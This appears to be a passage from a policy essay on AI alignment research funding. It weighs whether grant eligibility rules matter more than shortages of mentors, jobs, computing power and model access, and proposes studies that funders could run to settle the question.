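Coefficient Giving has published four case histories of people who used its transition grants, and they give mixed evidence on whether funding decides who enters the field. Alexandra Souly, formerly a software engineer at Microsoft, used a grant to pay for a master's degree in machine learning and now tests models for misalignment at AISI. Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance with one grant and began a doctorate at Cambridge with another. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology company, used his grant to move into AI safety and now works at SecureBio. He estimates that the move would have taken several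 months longer without the grant, so it sped up his move more than it changed his direction.

All four still work on AI safety or governance, but the funder chose which stories to tell, and people who apply for a transition grant have already decided to change fields. A tenured economist is a better test of whether eligibility rules matter, because she has a secure job and her own subject to return to. If no alignment grant is available to her, she will most likely continue with ordinary economics.

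There is very little evidence on whether grantees like her stay in alignment work. At least one grantee has returned: Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist, received interpretability money in Open Philanthropy's early round and now co-leads an Alignment Project grant, but he was not new to machine learning. No one has published a follow-up of SLES grantees, and the first Alignment Project grants are too recent for one.

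The Dutch winners went on competing for research money, but they had a mid-career grant from the same funder to aim for. Neither SLES nor the Alignment Project has given newcomers a similar next step, so the Dutch results may be less encouraging for alignment work.

### Mentors, jobs and computing power

A sceptic can argue that eligibility rules matter a little, but far less than shortages within the field. The best documented is the shortage of mentors. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety, who described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Even with funding, a senior researcher can mentor only so many people before quality suffers. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust.

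On this account, a foreign applicant's main problem is that nobody in the field has worked with her, and looser eligibility rules wouldn't change that. The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years, which would make entry even harder.

MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, and it has an interest in the result because it runs mentoring programmes and was asking for donations. The interviews also concern jobs rather than grants. A professor who wins a grant needs some advice but not weekly supervision.

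Surveys of people in the field support this. In *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel…*, a survey published on LessWrong, Australians and New Zealanders rated the lack of well-paid local jobs as the strongest barrier (3.11), followed by the lack of mentorship (3.03). They rated the difficulty of navigating grants and other funding lower. The survey is small, with 37 people in its breakdown by career path, and it could not reach anyone who had already given up.

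*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked AI safety and ethics experts what stops them from doing research with human participants. On average, they ranked lack of time first, funding second and access to participants third. The paper adds that weak mentoring and institutional support affect junior researchers most. These experts were already in the field, so their answers show what slows people down after they enter more than what keeps people out.

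Grants can relieve some of these shortages. A university can use one to free up a professor's time by releasing her from teaching, and a grant to an institution in Melbourne creates a local job. EA Funds argues that the field is shorter of organisations able to hire people than of fellowships and courses to train them. If so, rules that require a host organisation become more restrictive, because the shortage of employers also limits who can apply.

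Computing power is a more independent constraint. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Shared national computing resources in the United States don't even this out, since researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and roughly three-quarters of computing time from 2014 to 2023. A small American college could therefore meet every SLES eligibility rule and still be unable to run the experiments.

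Access to models matters too. MATS's interviewees said that outsiders cannot study how AI companies build safety measures into their products. Work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, avoids part of this problem, and the Thinking Machines credits are for such work. Theoretical research mostly avoids both problems.

Eligibility rules therefore probably matter less than mentors and jobs for someone at the start of a career, who would struggle to win a grant under any rules. They matter more for an established researcher who already has a salary, colleagues and a record of finished projects. She does not need a mentor, or much computing power if she works on theory. She may need only money for a student and some time away from teaching, and a location rule can deny her both.

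### Data that would settle the matter

Funders already have some of the most useful data. AISI could break down its applications and awards by type of employer as well as by region. Open Philanthropy could do the same for its 2025 call, which it described as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. Applicants wrote only an initial 300 words, so the call probably attracted people who would never have prepared a full proposal. If reviewers scored applicants from countries with few alignment researchers about as highly as American applicants, the claim that location rules exclude competitive people would be much stronger.

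Those figures would still leave out people who did not apply because they saw they were ineligible. A funder with a restrictive rule could invite short outlines from anyone, have reviewers score them without seeing the applicant's country or employer, and make clear that it could fund only eligible applicants. Few people would write an outline with no prospect of money, so the funder would need to offer something else, such as feedback or an introduction to another funder.

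Researchers could copy the Dutch design to learn whether grants change what people work on, and for how long. They would take alignment applicants just above and below the funding line and check, two and five years later, what share of each person's papers were about alignment and who was paying for the work. They should also ask the unsuccessful applicants whether they found other funding.

The Alignment Project alone is too small for this kind of study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in reapplication rates as large as the Dutch one (40% against 59%), a study needs about 107 people on each side of the funding cutoff. AISI turned down only 41 shortlisted proposals. Several funders would have to combine their records, or AISI could use the shortlisting cutoff instead, where it has hundreds of people to choose from. Not everyone shortlisted won a grant, but Ganguli dealt with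 a similar complication in the Soviet data.

A change in eligibility rules between two funding rounds would test whether those rules affect who enters alignment work. Companies could apply to the Alignment Project. If the academic grants that AISI expects to offer exclude them, researchers could track alignment work at start-ups before and after the change and compare it with work at universities, whose eligibility stayed the same. Interest in alignment is growing anyway, so a before-and-after count of start-ups alone would mix that growth with the effect of the rule. The comparison would work best if AISI kept the topics, grant sizes and reviewers the same and announced the new rule early enough for people to react.
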